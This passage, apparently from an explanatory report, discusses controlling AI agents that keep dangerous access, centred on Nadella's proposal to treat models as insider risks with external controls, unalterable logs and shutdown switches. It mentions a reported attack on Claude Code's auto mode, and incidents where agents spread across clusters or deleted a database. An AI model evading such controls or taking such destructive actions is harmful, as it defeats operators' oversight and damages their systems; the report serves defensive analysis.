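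An agent usually poses less risk in a sandbox than on a laptop, even if it has exceptions to the network restrictions. Its requests still pass through a proxy, and the operator has a list of what it can contact and can remove a permission with one change.

### Watching and stopping agents that keep their access

Whatever share of agents runs in isolation, some will need dangerous access, so their operators need other ways to limit the damage. In *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (October 2026), Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, proposes that companies treat AI models as they treat powerful employees, who may mean well but can still make mistakes or come under someone else's control. He sets aside whether a model has good aims and asks for systems that stay safe if it doesn't.

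Nadella's main requirement is that the controls on what a model can access and do sit outside the model. He says the company should assume from the start that the model is compromised. Every meaningful action should leave a record that people can read and nobody can alter, which is the purpose of Airlock's external ledger. An authorised person should always be able to pause or shut down a model mid-task. He also wants companies to test the whole system continuously, including its failures, and to tell the people affected when it fails.

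He accepts that models can usefully check one another, but warns that a company may end up with one model it doesn't understand watching another. A test by the security researcher Johann Rehberger shows how such checks can fail. According to Willison, Rehberger found an attack on Claude Code's auto mode that he says works 80% of the time. In a few runs Claude noticed the malicious program and tried to shut it down, but the automatic classifier, which had let the program start, blocked the command.

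Nadella's proposals matter most for the ten production agents in the example. If monitoring and a quick shutdown halved the loss from their failures, the company's expected loss would fall by about $50,000 a year, but the share of agents running in isolation would stay the same.

Halving the loss would require people to act quickly. A switch like OpenAI's Control Room, which halts a model in seconds, helps little if staff take hours to use it, as they did to stop the tests in July. A shutdown within an hour could have prevented much of the damage at Hugging Face, where the agents needed hours to spread from one machine to several clusters. It would not save a database that an agent deletes in two seconds, so the operator also has to restrict who can delete it.

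Microsoft has a commercial interest in this approach because it sells the systems that companies build around models, including other developers' models, and benefits if customers trust those systems. According to Sabin, the executives who quickly backed the essay included Nikesh Arora, who runs the security company Palo Alto Networks. But the central principle, that a program must not be able to tamper with the controls on it, dates from the 1970s, and the incidents of 2026 support it well.

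The essay is much less specific about how to apply that principle. Nadella doesn't explain how to decide which of an agent's thousands of actions are meaningful enough to record and review, or how a person could read the records fast enough to intervene. His emergency brake also stops only the agent. If the invoice agent has already changed the bank account number and the developer has accepted the change, the program will still print the new number after the agent is stopped.
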